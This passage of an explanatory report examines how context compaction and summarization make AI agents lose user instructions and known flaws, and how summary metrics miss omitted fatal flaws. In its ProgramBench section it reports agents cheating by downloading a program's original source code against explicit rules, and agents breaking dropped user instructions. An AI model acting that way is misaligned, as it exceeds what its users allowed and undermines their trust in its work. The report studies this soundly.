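In histories of only 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90%. The summaries were nearly as long for these histories as for those ten times longer, so summaries of the longer histories had to cover much more material, instructions included, in about the same space. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of position to the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history, closest to the latest instructions. In the earlier tests of long documents, models given 100 documents at once also seemed to favour the end.

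Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive. Repeating it helped, but most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions, with hardly any after 30. Starting it with "This is an important constraint:" raised survival in the tool-use histories from 24% to 38% with the same model and prompt. Also adding "For the rest of this session" didn't raise it further.

A model can fail to apply a constraint even when no summary has removed it, much as a reader of the full tutoring report might overlook a remark on an early page. Wang and colleagues also asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. Given a full tool-use history that never mentioned the constraint, it chose the right answer 46% of the time. Putting the constraint at the start of the full history raised this to only 65%, while putting it immediately after a summary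 raised it to about 98%.

### Keeping a separate list

Wang and colleagues propose keeping instructions in a list separate from the summary. A small language model reads each user message as it arrives and adds to the list any instructions that should continue to apply. The software attaches the list to the summary after every compaction. Between 90% and 95% of the inserted constraints survived this way, and the agent's model followed them 93% to 96% of the time.

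Adding a sentence that asked the summarizer to preserve constraints was much less effective. It raised survival from 1% to 25% for one model summarizing the chats and from 3% to 38% for another. The list also avoids the compounding described above, because later compactions don't rewrite it. However, the survival figures don't count temporary requests that the small model might wrongly add to the list, and these could be a nuisance in a long session.

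### Three rules against cheating

An agent may go through dozens of compactions in one task, and Salle and colleagues tracked what happened to its rules through them. They used ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation. Its instructions state three rules once, in the first message: don't copy the original's code or executable file, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

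The request for a summary asked for constraints that should persist, but an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. As in the telephone game, the loss was fast at first and then slowed. If every compaction had lost the same proportion of the remaining rules as the first did, 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth.

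The models differed greatly:

| Model | Rules missing from an average summary | Summaries missing all three rules | Average compactions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 4.9 |

The last column covers all three of the study's benchmarks, at the setting that triggered compaction earliest. The models that compacted most often had more influence on the averages for later compactions, and they also dropped the most rules. So part of the average's increase from 0.92 to 1.93 may also reflect which models were still being counted, and a single model's summaries may have deteriorated less than the averages imply.

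The loss of rules was hard to see in the scores. Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction started, and this barely affected the results of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But on a benchmark where agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or later. Its scores on the program-building test hardly changed.

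Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal is fixed and the agent's work is in files, so the agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading them, but not a rule that existed only in the deleted history. When the researchers scored every run that broke a rule as zero, runs with more compactions did worse. But those runs were also longer, so compaction may not have been the reason.

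### Whether lost rules caused the cheating

Some agents cheated, for instance by downloading the original source code. Salle and colleagues write in their main text that the cheating began before the first compaction, in which case missing rules couldn't explain how it started. Their appendix shows that this was true only of Claude Opus 4.6, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of 12 cheating runs. The two GPT models had 21 cheating runs, and the cheating began that early in only one. In 15 of those 21 runs, the latest summary no longer contained the rule the agent broke.

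That doesn't show the missing rule caused the cheating, since these models' summaries almost always dropped most rules. It is better to compare the rules a summary kept with the rules it dropped. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment gives more direct evidence that losing an instruction matters, because repeating the instruction after the same summaries cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The two studies used different models and tasks, so agents that obey a rule only when reminded of it may be common in one setting and rare in the other.

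### What real users lost

Salle and colleagues also analysed 44 coding sessions with real users from the SWE-chat collection. They had a language model extract 269 instructions that still applied when compaction occurred and check whether the next summary included each one. The summaries kept 81% of them.

The summaries lost some types of instruction more often than others. They dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as not touching a certain file. A second model judged the same summaries and found a higher overall loss, 24.5% instead of 19%, but the same broad pattern.

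The 81% and Wang and colleagues' 17% come from very different situations. The coding summaries only had to keep instructions relevant to the current task, while many of the constraints Wang and colleagues inserted, such as writing every number as a word, had little to do with the surrounding history. They also relied mostly on smaller models. Neither figure is a general rate at which summaries keep instructions, and the 17% would be a poor guide to what a current model does with an instruction central to its task.

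Half of the instructions missing from the coding summaries never became relevant again. When instructions did become relevant, the agent violated 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the kept ones, but this difference could again be due to chance.

### From instructions to flaws

Salle and colleagues suggest that rules disappear because a model summarizing its own work aims to keep what it needs to continue, and a rule is often needed only to continue *correctly*. Summaries lose many flaws for the same reason. Suppose an agent evaluating the tutoring programme notices early on that the sixth class's file won't load, mentions this in a message, and carries on with five classes. After compaction, its summary reads "Mean gain: 6 points. Next step: write the recommendation." The agent can finish the report from this summary, but the report will be wrong because the summary omits the missing class.

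The script on disk still skips the sixth class, so the agent could find the problem again, but it would have less reason to look for it. Compaction can therefore make an agent lose track of a flaw it had already recognized. If the agent had only mentioned in passing that it was treating the pupils who left like those who stayed, there might be no faulty file to reread.

But flaws differ from instructions in ways that make them harder to keep. A user addresses an instruction to the agent, and phrases like "from now on" show that it should last. Wang and colleagues' small model only has to read the user's messages, but the sign of a flaw may be one line of output among thousands, with nothing to mark it as important. A separate list could protect the flaws that an agent has recognized, but not the others.

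Flaws fare better than rules in other ways. If the agent intends to fix the script, the bug is part of its remaining work, which summaries are good at keeping. A flaw recorded as "load the sixth class and rerun the average" may therefore survive better than one recorded as "the average may be incomplete". Forgetting the bug also does no harm if the agent fixed it before compaction and the summary gives the correct gain of 3 points, whereas a forgotten rule has no corrected result to replace it.

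The compaction studies make it plausible that agents lose track of known flaws, but don't measure how often this happens. A direct test could plant a decisive flaw and a harmless one early in an agent's task, confirm that the agent noticed both, and check whether it still keeps track of them after each compaction.

### What people change when they retell

In early twentieth-century studies of repeated retelling, Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce an unfamiliar story from memory and found that they tended to make its odd details more conventional. In the tutoring report, the equivalent change would be to say that the average covers all six classes. If one writer makes this change without saying so, it will mislead everyone further down the chain.

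Retelling does more than wear away minor details. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) had people shorten 16 medical abstracts in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64. Each person saw only the previous person's summary. Other people summarized the original abstracts directly to the same lengths. Because the lengths matched, any difference between the two groups had to come from the repeated summarizing.

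Repeated summarizing did the most damage to the main conclusion, not to peripheral details such as how long a study lasted. The chains conveyed the main conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did, while less important facts about the participants tended to survive. This counts against the idea that compression preserves the main conclusion and loses everything else.

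In one of the abstracts, coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. As the summaries became shorter, the role of smoking became harder to follow, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the study. The adjustment for smoking was decisive by the counterfactual test, because the result points the other way without it.

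A single survival rate is also too simple to describe the chains, because key phrases became more likely to survive each further step while whole facts became less likely to. The trend for phrases would be expected if the fragile ones had already gone. People kept passing on words like "coffee" and "mortality" but lost track of how they were connected.

Repeated summarizing wasn't always harmful. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at summaries based on the best text from the previous step, most types of fact survived at least as well as in direct summaries of the original, though the conclusion was one of the exceptions. A good first summary may be easier for the next person to understand than a technical abstract. Expert knowledge helped people preserve facts when they worked from the original abstract, but made no significant difference when they worked from someone else's summary.

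### Content that spreads well

Some kinds of content have an advantage in retelling, even when they are strange. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT-3 material from five earlier experiments with people. Like the people, the model favoured negative, threatening and social information, details that fitted gender stereotypes, and biologically counterintuitive content, which breaks the usual rules for living creatures. Bartlett's finding therefore doesn't mean that every odd detail disappears, since for some, their oddness makes them easier to remember or more interesting to repeat.

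These experiments measured how much of the original content survived, but retelling also adds content. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted the additions and found that the stories' overall emotion stayed stable. People and models may keep specific negative details while adding material that balances them.

A warning can also survive without the facts behind it. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) describes chains of people passing on messages about a risk. The messages became shorter and less accurate, but the sense of danger survived and usually grew stronger. If the same thing happened to the tutoring report, the school board might hear that something was badly wrong with the programme without hearing about the sixth class. Its decision would then be right if the bug was fatal and wrong if it was harmless, and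 the board could not tell which.

Strong emotion is less useful for preserving a message with newer models. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed posts about changing jobs, which differed only in how emotional they were, through 100 steps. On a scale from 1 to 7, the intensity of the most emotional post fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and that of the next most emotional fell from 5.05 to 1.50. The posts were mostly happy, so they don't show what happens to a threat. Still, writing a warning in capitals probably won't protect it.

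Whether an argument survives may also depend on what accompanies it. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested arguments about housing and about a controversial speaker at a university. Some come to mind immediately, such as the risk of violence at the event, while others are valid but less obvious, such as the effect on the university's reputation. When the arguments were passed on separately, the two kinds survived about equally well. When they were together in one text, the obvious ones kept 25% of their key ideas and the less obvious ones 14%. The argument about reputation fell from 38% on its own to 15% when combined with others.

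### Whether a dull error has any advantage

"The loop stops one class short" is unexpected, but few people would find it worth repeating. It isn't threatening, social or disgusting, and it doesn't break any law of biology. In a report that also discusses costs, exam results and parents' opinions, it would probably resemble the less obvious arguments that survived poorly alongside others. Nothing in these experiments suggests that such an error has an advantage, and Bartlett's work suggests that people might correct it without noticing.

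The flaw's consequence is easier to pass on. "The district may be paying for a programme that doesn't work" is negative and concerns people's money and children. A writer who wants the flaw to survive several summaries could put it in the same sentence as this consequence, so that anyone who repeats the warning also has the reason for it. A specific number might also help. In the library chains, quantities survived much better than hedges, so "covers 5 of 6 classes" may work better than "may be incomplete", although percentages did badly in the same chains.

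*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion accumulated even in chains made up mainly of translations, where nothing has to be shortened. Less random output and more restrictive instructions reduced the distortion. These constraints might help prevent "five classes" from becoming "six", but they wouldn't make a summarizer include that detail in the first place.

None of these chains carried an error in a calculation, so whether one would survive is still a guess. *From Storytelling to Facebook* used a design that could settle the question. For each type of content, its researchers ran 60 chains of three people with a story containing an attractive detail, such as contaminated faeces as the source of a hospital outbreak, and another 60 with the same story containing a neutral detail. Similar chains could pass on two versions of the tutoring report, one with a script that skips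 a class and one with a script that reads the classes in reverse order. If the skipped class survived no better than the harmless change in order, its importance to the conclusion would not have protected it.

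## How summary scores treat an omitted flaw

Anyone can check whether a single summary omits a flaw by reading it against the original work. Developers who compare summarizers on thousands of documents usually rely on automatic scores, and many of these scores would be high even for a summary that omitted a fatal flaw.

### Comparing a summary with human ones

One common approach compares a summary with *reference summaries* written by people. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced scores that count overlapping units, such as words or pairs of words. The formula, as given in *Answer Summarization for Technical Queries* (2022), divides the number of matching units by the number of units in all the references. For single words:

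ROUGE-1 = reference words that the summary matches / all reference words

The *Pyramid* method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, compares facts instead of words. Each fact gets a weight equal to the number of reference summaries that contain it. A summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible for the same number of facts.

Suppose four people summarize the tutoring report and only one of them notices the skipped class. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone expresses each fact in the same words:

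| Sentence | References that contain it |
|---|---|
| Scores rose by 6 points. | 4 |
| Officials should fund more tutoring. | 4 |
| This gain exceeds the threshold. | 3 |
| Lessons took place on Tuesdays. | 2 |
| One whole class is missing. | 1 |

Each sentence has five words and shares none with the others, so the references contain 14 × 5 = 70 words. A summary with the first four sentences matches 65 of those words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.93. Its facts have a total weight of 13, the highest possible for four facts, so its Pyramid score is 1. If the summarizer replaces the sentence about Tuesdays with the one about the missing class, ROUGE-1 falls to 0.86 and the Pyramid score to 12/13, or 0.92. Both scores are higher for the summary that gives the day of the lessons than for the one that gives the fatal flaw.

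The next table repeats the calculation for cases where none or all of the references mention the flaw:

| References that mention the flaw | ROUGE-1, flaw omitted | ROUGE-1, flaw included | Pyramid, flaw omitted | Pyramid, flaw included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| One | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| All four | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

With either method, the reference writers decide what is important, and a rare fatal detail counts only if several of them notice and include it. If each writer has a 10% chance of spotting the bug, there is a 66% chance that all four miss it, in which case a summarizer loses points for reporting it.

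Researchers sometimes test such scores by damaging summaries on purpose and checking whether the scores fall. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses a language model to damage summaries by increasing amounts. Removing "minor" facts is only the second level of damage, well below swapping names or reversing the outcome. A score that dropped sharply when a summary lost a minor-looking but decisive fact would probably do badly on such a test.

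### Checking only what the summary contains

Faithfulness checks don't need reference summaries, but a summary can pass these checks without mentioning the skipped class. A check might also penalize a warning about the class. The report never states that its average leaves out a class, so a checker that reads only the prose could mark the warning as unsupported. A summary with five supported claims and the warning would then score 5/6, or 83%, and deleting the warning would raise the score to 100%.

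Rewording a summary without changing its meaning can also change these scores. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that one of them, AlignScore, often fell sharply when researchers reworded summaries of legal documents in this way.

Penalizing every omission wouldn't work either, because a summary has to leave most things out. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a text-similarity model trained to reward texts that keep nearly all the facts. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, its scores barely correlated with experts' ratings of factual consistency (0.02, compared with 0.21 before this training). A useful score has to distinguish omitting an important fact, such as the skipped class, from omitting a minor one, such as the Tuesday lessons.

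### Weighting facts by importance

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested whether scores react when an answer loses its most important fact. GPT-4o wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions, then made two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact wrong. If the question asked how many planets are in the solar system, an altered answer might list all the planets but omit the number eight. The researchers named the collection VITALERRORS.

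They compared two kinds of score. FActScore measures how many of an answer's claims a trusted source supports. Recall scores measure how many facts from a list, which GPT-4o drew up from source documents, appear in the answer. GPT-4o also labelled some of the listed facts as vital, meaning that an answer needs them. The table shows the results for the 3,000 questions with a single correct answer:

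| Score | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the source supports (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Listed facts included | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Vital facts included | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers that lack at least one vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore barely changed when the key fact was removed, whereas the share of vital facts fell by nearly half. Weighting by importance clearly helps, but the test may exaggerate how much. The edited answers contained 24% fewer claims than the originals, so the edits often removed more than one fact. Wanner and colleagues did not test a version with an equally long but unimportant passage removed, which would have shown how much of the fall came from length alone. GPT-4o also chose both which facts to remove and which to label as vital, so the two sets probably matched more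 closely than if separate judges had chosen them.

The measure in the last row of the table is poor at detecting a missing key fact. It flags 68% of the answers that lost their key fact, but also 54% of the originals. If 5% of answers lacked the key fact, a flag would raise the chance that a given answer lacked it to only 6.2%. The reader from the earlier examples, who should reject work when the chance of a fatal flaw exceeds 9.1%, would therefore ignore the flag.

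For open-ended questions, such as a request for someone's biography, the share of vital facts fell only from 40.9% to 29.9% when the key fact was missing. Wanner and colleagues point out that a biography has no obvious most important fact. "Summarize this report" is open-ended in the same way. If the question were "Can the district rely on the 6-point gain?", GPT-4o might label the skipped class as vital, but only if it was on the list of facts. A bug that the report never describes in words probably wouldn't be on that list.

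Another way to decide what is important is to define a reader. Persona Recall, a score in *Information Satisfaction* (2026), has a language model list what a described reader needs from a document, then measures how much of the list the summary covers. For a district official, the list might include "whether the calculation is sound", which would give a summarizer a reason to mention the bug. But the model could also leave that need off the list.

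Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *MED-OMIT*, came closest to scoring decisiveness. They looked for facts that a summary of a doctor-patient conversation had left out and weighted each by its importance to a simulated diagnosis. Their results broadly agreed with clinical experts' judgments. The equivalent for the tutoring report would be to have a model decide on funding with and without the fact about the skipped class. This method could give a rare fatal detail a high weight, provided the model making the decision understands what the detail implies.

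### Programs that look for omissions

Omissions can do more harm than invented facts. *dont ignore omissions* (Reiter, 2026) cites a study in which language models gave potentially seriously harmful answers in 23% of medical cases. In 76% of those answers, the potential harm came from an omission. Several programs now search for omissions directly.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) use past clinicians' summaries to judge what is important. They collected the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions and the summary a clinician wrote at the end of each stay. GPT-5-mini labelled whether each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes was reflected in the clinician's summary, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels. For a new patient, the program ranks the sentences in the notes and takes the top 100. A language model then checks which of these the AI-written summary doesn't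 cover, and the program presents those as possible omissions.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. When a model trained on past summaries judged importance, at least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. When GPT-5-mini judged importance instead, the numbers were 83 and 17. Learning from past summaries therefore worked better than asking a model what matters, at least among the highest-ranked candidates.

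Two gaps in the study matter for fatal flaws. The clinicians saw no harmless candidates as a control, so nobody knows how often they would have approved one. Lin and colleagues also didn't measure how many important omissions the program missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission.

OmitEHR defines importance as the probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content in the summary. A rare event can rank high if clinicians nearly always report it, as they presumably do with cardiac arrest. But if clinicians habitually overlook a certain kind of warning, the model will learn to rank it low. A similar model trained on summaries of school evaluations would probably rank the 6-point gain near the top, far above the assumption about the pupils who left.

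According to Lin and colleagues, EmbedKDECheck (2025) represents passages from the source and the summary as points in a space of meanings, and flags the parts of the source that have no summary text near them. It doesn't measure how important those parts are. Being unusual wouldn't make the skipped class less likely to be flagged, but the program would flag the Tuesday lessons just as readily.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested their own version of EmbedKDECheck on 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it. They measured how often a method gives a summary that omits the fact a higher omission score than one that includes it, where guessing gives 0.5. EmbedKDECheck scored 0.501. An adaptation of importance-aware recall, the approach in *Beyond Precision* (2026), scored 0.622, and the best competing method scored 0.640. These were the team's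 own versions of other researchers' methods, so the originals might do better.

Their own method, which changes the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes, scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the language model. A simpler version with one change per fact scored between 0.713 and 0.779. Its score fell to about 0.54 when they shuffled the changes so that they no longer matched the chosen facts, so the signal depended on the right fact. But its score was only about 0.6 after they subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, which suggests that much of the signal came from wording instead of meaning. Because someone has to choose the fact first, the method could help check whether summaries keep a known flaw, but it can't find an unknown one.

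### What a guarantee covers

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a summary keeps most of the important sentences:

P(share of important sentences kept ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, at least 80% of summaries should keep at least 80% of the important sentences. The method copies whole sentences from the source, using *conformal prediction*, which sets a cut-off from labelled examples:

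1. People or a model label the important sentences in a set of example documents. The experiments used 100.
2. A scoring method, such as a language model, rates the importance of every sentence in these documents.
3. For each document, the program finds the highest cut-off that would still keep a share β of the labelled sentences.
4. It sorts these 100 cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position α × 101, rounded down. With α = 0.2, this is the 20th.
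5. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above that cut-off.

If the new document is of the same kind as the examples, its highest safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among theirs. The chance that it falls below the 20th lowest is 20/101, or 19.8%, so the summary keeps enough of the important sentences at least 80% of the time.

This takes a lot of space. With the best scoring model, the program could remove only 37% of the sentences from company earnings calls at these settings, although just 10% of all sentences were important. When Kuwahara and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o mini for summaries that kept the required share of important information, only 55% to 70% did so. Having a model condense the selected sentences worked much better and gave summaries about as short, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rewriting.

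Whoever labels the examples decides what is important, so different readers can set different cut-offs for the same documents. Even if they label a fatal flaw as important, the guarantee allows the summarizer to omit it. With β = 0.8, a summary can omit one important sentence in five, which may be the one that describes the flaw. Setting β to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee is an average over all documents. If 5% of reports have a fatal flaw and α is 0.05, the summarizer could omit the flaw from all of those reports and still meet the guarantee.

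A stricter version would use only flawed reports as examples and label only the sentence that reveals the flaw. With 100 such reports and α = 0.1, the program would use the 10th-lowest cut-off, and the summary of a new flawed report would keep the flaw at least 90% of the time. But if the scoring model rated even ten of the 100 flaws as unimportant, the cut-off would be so low that the program might keep most of every report. This version also requires collecting 100 flawed reports, although Kuwahara and colleagues found that 50 examples could work about as well. It works only if a sentence or line of code in the report reveals the flaw, so no cut-off could preserve a flaw like a missing comparison group.

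*CARE* (2026) applies a related method to medical summaries. According to Lin and colleagues, it uses language models to judge how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it. Whether a rare detail counts therefore still depends on the models' judgments.

### A test with known flaws

It would be more direct to plant a flaw that is known to be fatal, have a model summarize the report, and check what happens to the flaw and the verdict. The tutoring report could serve as a small example if its appendix included every class's scores as well as the script. The first five classes again gained 6 points on average, and the researchers would make four versions:

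| | Sixth class lost 12 points | Sixth class gained 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Script skips the sixth class | Reports a gain of 6 but the true gain is 3, so the bug is fatal | Reports a gain of 6 but the true gain is 5.83, so the bug is harmless |
| Script includes the sixth class | Correctly reports a gain of 3 | Correctly reports a gain of 5.83 |

The two versions with the bug contain the same faulty line in the same place and differ only in the sixth class's scores. If summaries mention the bug in 10% of the fatal cases and 30% of the harmless ones, that would support the strong claim. Equal shares, or a higher share in the fatal cases, would count against it. A loss of 12 points might attract attention by itself, so we need the correct versions to show how often summaries mention the sixth class when the script has no bug.

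A full test would need many reports and different kinds of flaw, such as a stated assumption or a missing control. For each stated flaw, researchers would add a harmless detail of similar length, in a similar place and repeated as often. They would also have to confirm, by recalculation or expert review, that each planted flaw changes the conclusion.

A judge could measure retention by answering a yes-or-no question about each summary, such as "Does it say that the average leaves out a class?" Fox and colleagues found that separate verdicts on each fact accounted for most of the improvement in detecting omissions from clinical notes. Asking whether the summary is critical in general would be less useful, because a summary can sound critical without identifying what is wrong. For example, *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* reports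 that a model sometimes treated vaguely described methods as a problem of presentation instead of soundness.

Some readers would then use the summary to decide whether to fund the programme, and others would use the full report. If those with the full report also choose to fund it when the bug is fatal, the summary isn't to blame for the wrong decision. Repeating the full-report readings would show how often decisions change by chance, as in the decision-flip experiments on company filings. Researchers should report verdicts and retention separately, because a summary might give the correct gain of 3 points without explaining the bug.

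The summarizing model should also check the full report for errors in a fresh session, to distinguish flaws it missed from flaws it can detect but left out of the summary. Summaries of several lengths, such as 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, plus one with no limit, would help show whether compression removed the flaw.

The versions with a correct script give the false-alarm rate, the share of summaries that report an error that isn't there. If summaries mention 60% of fatal flaws, the expected loss for the reader in the earlier examples falls by 3 per report. That reader loses 10 by rejecting a sound report, so the benefit disappears if summaries raise false alarms about more than roughly 32% of sound reports.

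The test would also have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 360 independent reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% retention at the usual 5% significance level, or about 80 of each kind for a difference between 20% and 40%. Summarizing the same few reports many times wouldn't substitute well, because a model keeps and omits mostly the same things each time.

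No published study seems to have run this whole test, though several have used parts of it. In *ReviewerGPT* (2023), researchers planted one error in each of 13 short papers and asked GPT-4 to check the claims. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) compared a model's reviews of papers with and without inserted errors, and Dycke and Gurevych added harmless edits to a similar comparison. All three studies asked for criticism instead of a summary. Karkehabadi and colleagues worked with summaries but used fixed rules to remove facts, so their results don't show how often a model would have left those facts out.

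The famous failures would make poor test documents. Current models have probably read about the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, and might mention it in a summary of the debt paper without finding anything wrong in the text. Xi and colleagues' technique for planting errors could supply many unfamiliar flaws. Researchers would still need to check that the rest of each paper doesn't contradict the planted error, since a model could notice the contradiction without understanding why the flaw is fatal.
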